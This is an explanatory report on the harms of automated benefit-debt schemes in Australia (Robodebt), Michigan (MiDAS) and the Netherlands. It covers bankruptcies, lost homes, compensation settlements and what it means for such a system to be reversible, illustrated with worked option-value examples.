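Reviewing one case at a time in this way could not expose the main fault. Staff could follow every step and still demand money that nobody owed, because the method was wrong. The department had evidence of this from 2014, when its own analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. Holmes found that neither the Department of Human Services nor the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the underlying law, carried out a substantive review of whether the deaths and complaints had a common cause.

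The government was also counting on the scheme's savings. Holmes accepted that Tudge believed a Cabinet decision bound him to keep the scheme's basic features. But she found that he could still have investigated them and taken any concerns to a more senior minister. In early 2017 he made changes, including adding a manual step before averaging could produce a debt. Holmes thought he made them partly to improve the system and partly to repair its public image. She also found that he had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

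Taren Preston, a social worker, told the commission that when she reported people's distress, senior officers would reply "So sad, too bad", The Canberra Times reported.

The warnings about deaths and about the law also reached different people. By the end of July 2017, Tudge, the minister, knew that two families had connected a suicide with the scheme. Campbell, the head of his department, knew that the leading barrister Peter Hanks had criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference on 20 July, because the department's chief lawyer had sent her a summary that evening. Tudge later told the commission that officials should have considered raising the criticism with him. Neither warning led to a review of whether the scheme should continue.

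Tudge rejected the finding that he was indifferent to the suicides. He said it was standard practice to investigate every suicide linked with Centrelink, and that its social workers dealt with about 5,000 referrals a year for people at risk. His response is partly fair, since a suicide by someone on benefits does not by itself show that a debt programme is at fault. But Holmes criticised these investigations for looking only at individual cases. The referrals also show that many people at serious risk depended on the agency, which was a reason to take particular care before sending automated demands.

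Holmes concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty had become apparent at the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it ended. She also concluded that abandoning or drastically changing it in early 2017 would have averted an enormous amount of misery.

Miller and Kathleen Madgwick were still calling for someone to be held accountable when they went to Canberra in November 2025 to see a petition with more than 15,000 signatures presented to parliament, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt families call for end to protection racket* (2025). The anti-corruption investigation that reported four months later, NACC (2026), covered the proposal that went to Cabinet, the department's dealings with the Ombudsman and consultants, and events in 2018. Holmes had not referred the handling of the deaths to the NACC.

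## What happened to people who went bankrupt or lost their homes?

Bankruptcy, eviction and job loss are harder to reverse than a debt, which a government can refund, but they are not as final as a death. A court or an agency can undo parts of them, though this usually gets harder with delay. The best evidence on bankruptcy comes from Michigan, where false fraud findings created very large debts. The Dutch evidence is better on housing and work.

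### How US$3,000 became a bankruptcy

Nancy DeRocco lived in a Detroit suburb and worked for a credit card processing company. Michigan's unemployment agency decided that it had overpaid her about US$3,000 in 2012 and that she had committed fraud. Bridge Magazine interviewed her in early 2017 and saw the agency's records of what followed.

Michigan law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. In *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, a guide for bankruptcy lawyers, Gerdes (2016) gives the example of a US$6,000 overpayment that becomes a US$30,000 debt. Penalties and interest raised DeRocco's US$3,000 to more than US$14,000. The agency had posted its messages to an online account, and she said she never saw them. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but she learned of the finding only after the agency had begun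 taking her tax refunds, which cost her more than US$2,000.

In the summer of 2015 the agency also began garnishing her wages, taking a quarter of her pay. She asked it to waive the debt because of hardship, and it replied that it could not waive a debt that arose from fraud. She filed for bankruptcy that October. "The garnishment put me right over the edge," she said. She added that she had barely been managing before, so the garnishment was probably the deciding cause of her bankruptcy but not the only one. Her lawyer, Jennifer Lord, found no evidence that she had meant to deceive anyone.

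Other people came close to the same point. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, discovered in March 2015 that the agency wanted US$84,000 from him, apparently over benefits he had already successfully defended before a judge. By February 2017 it had taken more than US$14,000 from his pay and said he still owed nearly US$70,000. At about US$200 a week, the rest would have taken him almost seven more years to pay off, even without further interest. He was struggling to pay his mortgage and kept up partly because his lender gave him 15 extra days each month. Robert Nevins, whose take-home pay fell from US$1,000 to about US$650 every two weeks, did fall behind on his bills.

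### Why bankruptcy gave only limited relief

Bankruptcy is supposed to free people from debts they cannot pay, but US law makes an exception for money obtained by fraud. When an accused person filed for bankruptcy, Michigan's agency used this exception to ask the judge to keep the whole debt in place, including the penalty. Lawyers connected with the University of Michigan's unemployment clinic wrote in 2016 that the state had seldom done this before MiDAS and now did it routinely. The accusation that had lost DeRocco her hardship waiver could therefore also stop bankruptcy from clearing the debt.

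The agency often argued that its own finding had already settled whether the person had committed fraud. Several bankruptcy judges rejected this because the agency had reached its findings without a hearing. In Barrid Green's case, the judge noted that nobody had even identified the examiner who made the decision. But after hearing the evidence himself, he found that Green had certified that he was not working when he in fact held a part-time job with the city of Grand Rapids. Green remained liable for US$7,984 in benefits and US$31,416 in penalties.

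An innocent person could win such a case, but only by fighting the state in court while bankrupt. Settling was easier, and according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies*, people had a strong incentive to pay the state something so that it would stop taking their wages, even when they believed they had done nothing wrong.

DeRocco's bankruptcy did help her. In February 2016 the court cut her remaining balance from US$11,933.57 to just over US$3,300, which she was to pay at US$200 a month. However, a court might later treat her payments under the bankruptcy as voluntary, in which case she could not recover them even if the class action against the agency succeeded.

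### How many people went bankrupt or lost a home?

Michigan House Democrats said in a statement that the state's unemployment agency had revealed that 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy after MiDAS falsely accused them of fraud. This is the only overall figure for bankruptcies. The agency was in a good position to count them, since bankruptcy courts notify creditors.

The 1,100 bankruptcies came after the accusations, but the figure does not show that the accusations caused them. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan residents wrongly accused of unemployment fraud by glitch, allowed to sue state* reports that the agency's error caused the 1,100 bankruptcies, although it also says that "a few" of the accused filed. Some would have gone bankrupt anyway, because most had recently been out of work. If one in 200 of the about 40,000 wrongly accused people would have done so in any given year, that makes 200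 bankruptcies a year, or 600 in three years. The rate is invented for illustration, and the true one could be higher or lower, but a large share of the 1,100 might have had other causes.

There is good reason to think that the fraud findings caused many of the bankruptcies. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) reports that one bankruptcy lawyer had as many as 30 cases involving agency debts in 2015, compared with at most one a year before MiDAS. These cases come from a single practice, and some of the clients may have owed the money. Still, a sudden debt of US$10,000 or more, collected directly from wages, could easily make someone insolvent. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of reporting by the Detroit Free Press says only that hundreds of people "may have been" forced into bankruptcy.

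There is no reliable total for foreclosures and evictions. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, which represented claimants, listed lost homes among the harms in Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022). Carr writes that many claimants lost homes to foreclosure and that others lost vehicles, and House Democrats said the same in 2017. None of the three gives a number. The director of the university clinic told The Guardian that desperate clients had said they were going to lose their houses, which is evidence that they were at risk but not of how many lost them. Jack Lessenberry wrote in a December 2017 commentary for Michigan Public, *The state has taken steps to fix wrongful insurance fraud penalties*, that nobody yet knew how many families had gone bankrupt or lost homes.

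These losses are hard to count because a bank that forecloses on a house has no reason to tell the unemployment agency, and a landlord's court papers record unpaid rent but not why the tenant could not pay. People who moved out before an eviction, or sold a house to avoid foreclosure, may not appear in any court record. Researchers could get a usable estimate of bankruptcies and foreclosures by matching the agency's list of accused people to bankruptcy filings and county property records, and doing the same for unaccused claimants as a comparison. The estimate would still miss people who moved out or sold before a court case.

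Robodebt was less likely to bankrupt people directly. The Australian government collected just under A$2,000 per person on averaged debts, and Australia had no penalty comparable to Michigan's. But people on benefits often have no savings, so they may have to borrow or sell a car to pay even that much.

### Work and housing in the Netherlands

The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen found that most of the Dutch parents who took part in its research had lost a job or a place in education. Without the benefit to pay for childcare, they could not go to work or class. Some did not apply again because they feared another demand for repayment. One parent who already had a job in prospect had to drop out of a course because neither the children's grandmother nor their father could look after them.

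Other parents worked extra hours or took several jobs, but bailiffs seized part of their wages. Some who worked in finance lost their jobs because they were in debt. The loss of income made the original debt harder to pay, while creditors added fines and collection costs. Parents put off paying health insurers and energy companies, or took out expensive loans. Some had their utilities cut off and turned to food banks.

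Many families moved to smaller homes or less attractive neighbourhoods. Some stayed with friends or relatives, and others lived for a time on the street or in their cars. One parent became homeless after the authorities withheld every benefit the family received, including help with the rent. Families who kept their homes often feared eviction and could not afford repairs. Some went years without floor coverings or hung newspaper in the windows instead of curtains.

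The commission was investigating child placements, so it heard from people who had fared especially badly. Its findings show how a benefit recovery could lead to homelessness, but not what share of the more than 25,000 recognised victims lost a home. Some of the families it heard from had serious problems before the recoveries began, but the commission found many that had previously lived quietly or could have kept their difficulties under control.

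Like a fraud finding in Michigan, the Dutch label of "intent or gross negligence" disqualified people from relief, whether a computer or an official had accused them of dishonesty. Most of the parents the commission spoke to had been given the label or called fraudsters, which shut them out of debt assistance, often for several years. By the time they could get help, their debts had grown.

### What a court or agency can undo

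Money taken from wages and tax refunds is the easiest loss to reverse. The Michigan Supreme Court described one such case in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, the lead claimant in the class action, that he owed US$19,910. He disputed this on time, as the process required, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, almost ten months after telling him he owed the money, the agency declared its findings void. It later returned everything it had wrongly taken.

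Getting money back could also be expensive. Nevins won an order for the return of US$6,000 in wages but paid US$2,000 in legal fees. The US$20.8 million in general refunds the state announced in 2017 left out the late-payment charges and court costs families had run up elsewhere, according to House Democrats quoted in Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

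A bankruptcy is harder to erase. US judges can reopen a closed bankruptcy case, and once the scale of the errors became known, Michigan lawyers began asking whether they could use this power for people who had settled debts they might never have owed. Reopening a case might cancel the settlement and return the payments, but it would not give the person the mortgage or lease they were refused in the meantime. Federal law lets credit agencies report a bankruptcy for up to ten years, which is long enough to cover most of a child's time at school or the years when someone is best able to buy a house.

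Criminal convictions are also difficult to undo, because an agency can withdraw its own finding but only a court can set aside a conviction. FOX 2 Detroit reported that 350 people had pleaded guilty to fraud they did not commit. It also reported that some of the accused had failed background checks for jobs.

Foreclosure is close to final. After a foreclosure auction in Michigan, most homeowners have six months to buy the house back by paying the auction price plus interest and costs. Few people who have just defaulted on a mortgage can raise that much. After that, the buyer owns the house, and the former owner can usually challenge the sale only if there was fraud or a serious irregularity in the foreclosure. A false accusation by the unemployment agency doesn't qualify, because the owner really had missed the mortgage payments, even if the state had wrongly taken the money that would have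 covered them.

This protects buyers who had nothing to do with the agency's mistake, and few people would want to evict a second family to compensate the first. It also makes quick correction important. Someone whose house was auctioned in the summer of 2015 would normally have lost the right to buy it back by early 2016, about a year before the state agreed to a general settlement. If the agency had corrected the error before the missed payments, returning a few thousand dollars might have saved the house. Once the house was lost, the owner would need the price of another one, and even that would not restore the same home, neighbours or school. Tenants are in a similar position once a landlord has let their home to someone else.

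Legal deadlines can also make a recoverable loss permanent. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people suing the state over a seizure without due process had to act within six months of first losing property. Bauserman had met that deadline, but Karl Williams, another of the three named claimants, had missed it, and his claim failed. The court did not decide until 2022, by four votes to three, that the remaining claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. Until then it was unclear whether they could claim more than the money the agency had taken, such as damages for a lost house or a bankruptcy.

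Even people who got their money back did not recover everything. Michigan Public's *Caught in unemployment insurance "mess," Garden City man fined $25,000 for fraud* describes David Vela, who learned of a US$6,500 fraud finding four years after it supposedly arose. The agency had posted the notice to an old address and did nothing more when the letter came back. By the time he found out, he owed more than US$25,000. A judge ruled that the agency had wrongly taken more than US$4,800 of his wages, and it repaid him more than a month later. During the seizures, he worked 12-hour days to make up the money, slept badly and quarrelled with his wife.

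The Dutch commission heard of young people who had used their student loans to support their households, which left them in debt and with less money for their studies. Cancelling their parents' debt to the tax authority does not cancel those loans. Carr wrote in 2024, the year a court approved the Michigan class action settlement, that many of those affected were still failing credit checks.

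## How much can refunds and compensation put right?

A refund returns money that a government took from people, while compensation pays for what the government cannot give back, such as months of fear, a lost home or a death. A single total that combines the two can hide how much of it was people's own money being returned.

Goodin's *Theories of compensation* (1989), an essay in political philosophy, starts from the idea that compensation serves to right what would otherwise be a wrongful injury. Goodin distinguishes two kinds. Means-replacing compensation gives people new means to pursue the ends they already had, as when an airline loses a violinist's instrument and pays for an equally good one. Ends-displacing compensation helps people pursue different ends, with the aim of leaving them about as well off overall. If the violinist loses a hand, money cannot restore the ability to play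 and can only make some other life more comfortable.

Money wrongly collected as a debt is the easiest loss to put right, because one dollar can replace another. But the refund has to arrive in time. Suppose a student drops out in 2016 because the government is collecting a false debt, and gets the money back in 2020. The refund will still pay the fees, but the student is four years older and may now have a family to support. The longer a refund takes, the less likely people are to be able to spend it on what they had wanted.

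Compensation can only partly make up for a lost house. Enough money will buy the family another one, which restores their shelter and security, but it won't replace the particular home they were attached to.

For a mother whose son has died, money can cover the funeral and her own medical treatment. Beyond that, it can only help her pursue other ends. *The Irreplaceability of Place* (Madock, 2021) argues that both of Goodin's kinds of compensation fail when the thing lost is irreplaceable, and that the ends-displacing kind may add to the harm. Madock is writing about islanders who lose their homeland, but the argument applies at least as strongly to the loss of a child. An offer of money can seem to put a price on the child, depending partly on what the payer says the money is for.

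### Where Robodebt's A$2.4 billion went

Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The amounts in the two Federal Court judgments add up to the same figure:

| Item | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Debts cancelled before the government had collected them | About A$1,012 million | Ended a false demand |
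| Money collected and refunded | About A$751 million | Returned people's own money |
| First settlement, 2021 | A$112 million | Paid something like interest, and legal costs |
| Second settlement, 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million | Pays for other harm, and for legal and administrative costs |

The largest item, the cancelled debts, involved no payment. Cancellation was a relief to people whom debt collectors were still pursuing, but the government gave up only money it had no right to demand. The two settlements add up to A$660.5 million, or about 27 percent of the total, and are the only part that goes beyond cancelling the debts and returning what the government had taken.

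The first settlement did little more than compensate people for the delay in their refunds. As the Federal Court of Australia explained in 2021, the government had already refunded A$707.9 million and promised to refund the rest, so the remaining claims were mainly about interest. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, the payments were made in September 2022. About 394,000 people shared what was left after legal costs, an average of at most A$263 each. Roughly 52,000 people who had received unlawful demands but never paid them got nothing, because in the judge's view they had suffered no economic loss. The judge also thought the claims for distress were weak, and saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

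The royal commission then made thousands of documents public. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked to appeal against the settlement, arguing that the court would not have approved it had it seen them. They could now accuse officials of misfeasance in public office, which means acting without legal power while knowing or recklessly disregarding both that the power is lacking and that someone is likely to suffer. The government settled after mediation in July 2025. The people affected therefore got a chance at compensation for their wider losses only because the commission had published what officials knew.

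The Federal Court of Australia approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It sets aside A$475 million for compensation, which would average A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 people registered. The company that financed the case asked for A$71.25 million of this, and the judge awarded it A$35 million, which lowers the average to about A$3,500.

Individual payments will vary widely. People from whom the government collected money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who never paid can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them in another way. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment instead, which covers:

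- financial losses the debt caused, apart from the debt itself and interest on it
- up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed from a financial loss
- up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness
- aggravated damages, with no fixed limit, where the way the government pursued the debt made the harm worse.

Many people will get nothing because they did not register. The registration rate was about 34 percent. Class members who neither registered nor opted out have also lost the right to sue over the same claims. The 2021 settlement had not required registration. The judge considered the rate neither impressively high nor troublingly low, but accepted that many people in the class probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy. The people Robodebt hurt most may therefore be among the least likely to have registered.

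For people still on benefits, a payout could also have reduced what they received from Centrelink. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that in September 2026 the government announced a bill to exempt the payouts from tax and income tests. The following month, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* said recipients would pay no tax on the money and need not report it as income. But they must still report changes to their bank balances and assets, so someone who saves the payout may need to check whether it affects their benefit.

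### Can bereaved families claim?

The 2021 settlement did not provide for bereaved relatives. Before the court approved the second settlement, Felicity Button, one of the people pursued under Robodebt, told SBS News that there was still no compensation for families who had lost someone. Some of these families can in fact claim, but the conditions are strict.

Under the terms in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), a relative or other person close to someone who died must show that an averaged debt materially contributed to the death. They must also have a recognised psychiatric illness to which the death materially contributed. They cannot take a fixed payment and must go through an individual assessment. Separately, the dead person's estate can claim for losses that person suffered while alive, and for reasonable funeral costs if the debt contributed to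 the death.

Proving the link between a debt and a death will be difficult for most families. Jenny Miller, for example, needed a royal commission to get her son's file. A parent who can prove the link but has no diagnosable illness gets nothing in their own right because the settlement, like Australian negligence law generally, does not pay for grief alone. The settlement mostly pays for things money can help with, such as treatment and a funeral, and does not include an amount for the loss of the person who died.

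Kathleen Madgwick, whose son Jarrad died on the day he learned of a debt, says the Commonwealth now gives its waiver of that debt as the reason for excluding her from the class action. In a petition of 30 September 2026, *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, she writes that she reported his death to Services Australia and disputed the debt, and that the minister then ordered officials to waive it. By her account, officials raised and waived the debt on the same day, 4 June 2019, when they already knew he had died.

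This is Madgwick's account of the Commonwealth's position. If she is right, officials cancelled a debt at her request and that cancellation now prevents her from getting compensation. The published terms do not obviously support that reason. They expressly include people whose debts the government never collected, so a waiver alone should not disqualify anyone. The dates may matter more. If officials formally raised the debt only on 4 June, the Commonwealth could argue that no debt officially existed when Jarrad died, even though he already believed he owed one.

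The judge had thanked both mothers in June for their fortitude at the approval hearing.

### What "100 percent" meant in Michigan

Michigan announced US$20.8 million in refunds in 2017 and later paid another US$20 million to settle the Bauserman class action. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, almost nine years after the case began. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge congratulated the lawyers on winning "100 percent" or better for the people they could represent.

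The case excluded most of the about 40,000 people MiDAS had falsely accused. The legal deadline limited it to those whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 claimed.

The 100 percent refers to money the state seized. After lawyers' fees of about US$6.6 million and other costs, the fund had US$8.8 million left for economic losses, or about US$2,745 per person. MIRS reports an average economic award of US$1,923 and a supplement of US$1,139, a total slightly higher than the pool could pay. Another US$4.4 million went into a hardship pool for people who had been through events such as bankruptcy or eviction. It was to pay 969 people an average of US$4,131.

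A person who went bankrupt might therefore receive about US$7,000 in all. That could pay a deposit on a rented flat or replace an old car, but it would not buy back a house or shorten the time a bankruptcy stays on a credit record. One of the lawyers told Bridge Michigan (2024) that everyone in the class would get more than 100 percent of their losses, which is true only if "losses" means the money seized. Michigan's Attorney General, Dana Nessel, was more accurate when she conceded in *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023) that the settlement "cannot undo the hardships".

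Class members also bore much more of the cost of their case than those in Australia. Their lawyers' fees took nearly a third of the fund. In Australia, the government is paying the lawyers and administrators on top of the compensation, and the financing company gets about 7 percent of the compensation.

### The Dutch recovery programme

The Dutch government pays much larger sums. Every parent it recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000 without having to prove losses of that amount, and a full assessment can raise the figure. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 people, up from about 25,000 in mid-2022. About 60 percent of them received exactly €30,000 after the full assessment, and the average was about €40,400, as ministers told parliament in *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

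A flat sum saves people from having to document what happened to them ten years earlier, but officials still have to decide who qualifies. A quick first check missed 14,805 parents who were later accepted after the full assessment, about a third of all recognised victims. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) links to a report that thousands of other parents received compensation they were not entitled to, and that the government will not ask for it back. The government could hardly demand repayment after a scandal about ruinous clawbacks.

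For some parents €30,000 was far too little. They can claim for further losses through a government website, MijnHerstel ("My Recovery"), or through a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH). At SGH, parents tell their story and staff use it to work out the damage. SGH had completed more than 1,700 settlements by March 2026, which paid an average of over €76,000 more. The parents who finished early may have had unusually heavy losses, so this average may not hold for those still waiting.

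The programme also tries to repair the secondary damage that Michigan's refunds did not address. It has paid off private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each, and 115,368 children have received payments averaging about €7,000. In Goodin's terms, clearing debts replaces means particularly well, because it frees the family's income for what they would otherwise have spent it on.

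All this had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, out of a budget of €11.3 billion. Just over €1.7 billion of that spending was basic compensation for parents. At its largest, in early 2025, the recovery agency had the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff.

Members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives. The government gave no number and said that it was ultimately up to the victims to pick up their lives with the money and support on offer. This was a candid reply and probably the only possible one, because a ministry can count payments but has no record of how each family would have lived without the recoveries.

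### Does a payment matter if it cannot repair the loss?

Courts regularly award money for harm it cannot repair, such as deaths on the roads and in hospitals. The same limit applies in these three scandals, where a settlement cannot restore a son or a childhood. People can also value a payment as recognition that someone wronged them, regardless of what it buys.

Whether money conveys recognition depends on how the payer offers it. Madeleine Hayenhjelm's *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos* distinguishes apologetic compensation, in which the payment expresses regret, from non-apologetic compensation, which only tries to make good a loss. On the dominant view that Hayenhjelm describes, money cannot fully repair a moral wrong without an apology or a punishment.

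The second Robodebt settlement doesn't fit either description neatly. The Commonwealth settled without admitting liability, as is usual, although it had earlier admitted that it had no proper legal basis for the averaged debts. The clearest acknowledgement came from the judge, who wrote that the people who devised and promoted the scheme had acted with contempt for people's rights. The Commonwealth and the applicants did agree to add a category for bereaved relatives, which the judge said reflected the documented deaths. A family that officials had rebuffed for years may value being able to claim under that category more than the amount they receive.

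The Dutch programme offers some evidence that people want to be heard as well as paid. Hart van Nederland reports that MijnHerstel can produce an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three months and has waiting lists in some regions. Four out of five parents still choose SGH. Recognition is a likely reason, since SGH begins by listening to them. Some may also expect more money from SGH or distrust another government website.

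Compensation is worth paying even for harms it cannot repair, but being able to pay afterwards does not entitle a government to risk those harms. Goodin notes that a school of welfare economists judged policies by whether the winners could compensate the losers. This test makes sense for a wrongly collected A$2,000, provided the government returns the money soon and with interest. When someone dies, no payment could leave that person as well off as before, so the winners' gains cannot settle whether the policy is justified.

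Robodebt did badly even in financial terms. The government had expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The government later refunded what it had unlawfully collected and agreed to pay up to A$660.5 million more.

### The harm that waiting can do

Slow redress leaves people living with the original damage. A family with unpaid debts can lose its home while an official is still calculating what the state owes it. By March 2026, 242 parents had used the Dutch recovery programme's emergency procedure to try to prevent an eviction or the seizure of their property.

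Delay also makes losses harder to prove. One objector to the second Robodebt settlement pointed out that many victims had been too poor to see a doctor at the time, and now had to produce evidence of the harm. The judge expected the administrators to be sensible about missing documents. But the first individual payments are not due until mid-2028, almost thirteen years after the scheme began. By then, a claimant may be trying to explain why they left a job or a course in 2016.

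The Dutch delays have continued even under court order. At the end of 2025 the recovery agency had 8,703 undecided objections from parents. Courts had ordered it 17,937 times to reach a decision by a particular date, and it had missed the deadline 14,083 times. In a late 2025 survey of parents who had been through the objection procedure, 41 percent gave it a failing mark, and fewer than half thought the final decision did justice to their situation.

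None of these figures measures how much the waiting itself has damaged anyone's health or finances. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar families who were paid at different times. But the ways waiting could do harm are plausible, and the government accepts one of them, prolonged uncertainty. It refused to extend the deadline for claiming further losses partly because this would leave parents uncertain for longer.

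The Dutch flat payment and the Australian fixed payments are quick, but only because nobody takes the time to examine what each person lost. Offering both a fixed payment and an individual assessment is a sensible compromise, but the slower assessment route must have enough staff.

In March 2026 the Dutch government still thought it could compensate all parents by the end of 2027. By September the minister in charge, Sandra Palmen, warned that it would miss this target unless the work sped up, and that further delay would be disastrous. SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675. The higher rate implies a backlog of roughly 10,000 claims, which would take until the summer of 2029 to clear at 300 a month.

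## What can it mean to call a system reversible?

The Dutch childcare recoveries ended in 2019, but the government is still trying to repair the damage. One person may call the recoveries reversible because they stopped, while another may call them irreversible because families are still waiting. They can agree on all the facts, because they mean different things by "reversible".

The same ambiguity arises in research on nuclear power. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) sets two conditions for calling a technology reversible: a society must be able to stop developing and using it, and to undo its bad outcomes. The expansion of nuclear power in the United States had stopped by the end of the 1970s, but the waste stays dangerous for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle.

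For official decisions about people, Bergen's "undoing" needs to be split into annulment and restoration, because a state can cancel a decision in law without repairing what it did to the person. Recoverable control also needs its own test, because the power to stop a system is of little use if nobody can do its work afterwards.

| Sense | Test | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | From a known date, the system makes no new decisions under any legal power | Whoever runs it, or a minister or court able to give them orders |
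| Annulment | No past decision has legal force, and the state has returned everything it took | The agency, a court or parliament, using records of who paid what |
| Restoration | Each person is where they would have been without the decision, in every respect they have reason to care about | The agency, but also landlords, employers, lenders and doctors; sometimes nobody can |
| Recoverable control | On any given day, people could switch the system off and do its work acceptably without it | Lawmakers and managers, who must keep the staff, records and legal powers before anything goes wrong |

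Restoration is the hardest to check. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2018) notes that outsiders may never know whether an attempt to repair a loss was enough.

### A city that evicts by software

A hypothetical city rents out 20,000 flats. Its software compares tenants' declared earnings with tax records and ends the lease of anyone who seems to have underreported their income.

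In March the mayor switches off the software, which by then has wrongly ended 400 leases. The notices remain valid, and bailiffs enforce them until the summer. Switching the software off protects tenants it had not yet reached but does not help those whose leases it had already ended. Michigan's agency likewise kept collecting money under old fraud findings after it had stopped making automatic ones.

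In September a court cancels all 400 decisions, and the city returns the fines. One of the tenants had lived across the landing from her sister for thirty years. The ruling clears her name, but she can't have her flat back because another family now has a valid lease on it, so she lives an hour away. Annulling past decisions also doesn't necessarily stop the software. Every January, the city could cancel and refund the previous year's errors while the software kept making new ones. Australia's government did this on a small scale when it cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt and kept Robodebt running.

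A city can lose recoverable control even if it undoes all the harm to its tenants. Suppose the software only sets rents, and its mistakes never exceed a few euros. The city finds each one within a week and repays it with interest, leaving every tenant as well off as before. But the city has dismissed its rent officers, and the formula belongs to a supplier. If the supplier triples its price, the city cannot leave, because nobody at city hall knows how to work out a rent. It could switch the software off for an afternoon but would need it again before the next bills went out.

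The opposite can also happen. A second city uses the eviction software but has its forty housing officers decide one case in ten by hand so that they stay in practice. It owns its records and its rules. When the software turns out to be faulty, the mayor switches it off and the officers take over the next day. But a man whom the software evicted in January died on the street in February, and the city cannot undo his death even though it kept control of the system throughout.

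The two cities could have bought their software from the same supplier. As Bergen argues about nuclear plants, the same equipment can be easier to give up in one country than in another, because reversibility depends on institutions and infrastructure as well as on the machine. Improving one kind of reversibility can also reduce another. A treatment now in development might shorten the dangerous life of nuclear waste to between 500 and 1,000 years, but it needs extensive infrastructure that a country could then find hard to abandon. Similarly, a central system that logs every decision makes wrongly collected money easy to return, but offices that no longer keep their own files come to depend on it.

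### What it is worth to keep a choice open

The economic theory of irreversible choice began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers a stand of virgin redwoods that the authorities can either keep for recreation or open to logging. They can log a preserved forest later, but they cannot bring back one they have cut down. If they do not yet know what the forest is worth, logging it now also prevents them from acting on what they would have learned. Arrow and Fisher conclude that anyone calculating the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should reduce them "to reflect the loss of options it entails".

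Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who treats the average of each uncertain quantity as if it were certain will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. The argument for caution therefore rests on the value of information rather than aversion to risk.

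The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of a similar choice. If the authorities preserve a forest for one period and then clear it for farming, they gain 140 in total. If they continue to preserve it, they gain 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. By waiting to find out before they decide, they can gain 320 if it is valuable and 140 if it is not. If they had promised at the start to preserve the forest for ever, they would gain only 60 if it was not valuable, so a promise never to act can also give up a valuable choice.

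Waiting has this extra value only if the future is uncertain, at least one of the choices is irreversible, and the decision-maker can expect to learn something in the meantime. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing when no further information will come.

### An off switch in two periods

The same reasoning applies to a government considering a new automated system. Suppose the system has a 0.8 probability of being good, with a gain of 10 in each of two periods, and a 0.2 probability of being bad, with a loss of 30 in each. Nobody can tell beforehand which it is, but it becomes clear after the first period.

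| Choice | If the system is good | If the system is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with a way to stop | 10 + 10 = 20 | −30 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 |
| Adopt now, with no way to stop | 20 | −60 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 |
| Run a harmless pilot, then adopt if good | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Adopt now and stop, but the first victims go on losing 30 | 20 | −60 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 |

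The power to stop a bad system raises the value of adopting now from 4 to 10 and changes the best decision. A pilot gives up an expected gain of 8 in the first period. If the government can stop the system, the pilot avoids an expected loss of only 6, so adopting at once is better. If the government cannot stop it, the pilot avoids an expected loss of 12 and is the better choice.

In the last row the government can stop the system and does so promptly, yet adopting now is worth 4, the same as if there were no off switch. This happens when the system would have harmed the same people in both periods. A false fraud record, for example, can lead to someone losing a job next year even if the agency has stopped producing fraud findings. If the system would have harmed new people in the second period, stopping it would still protect them. Leaving the system on would then be worth −2, and stopping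 it would bring the value back up to 4, which is still only half the value of the pilot.

Most real harms persist in part after a system is switched off. With a working off switch, adopting now is worth 10 if none of the first period's harm continues and 4 if all of it does. If more than a third continues, adopting now is worth less than the pilot. Someone deciding whether to adopt such a system therefore needs to know how long the harm from its mistakes would last, as well as how quickly the government could stop the system.

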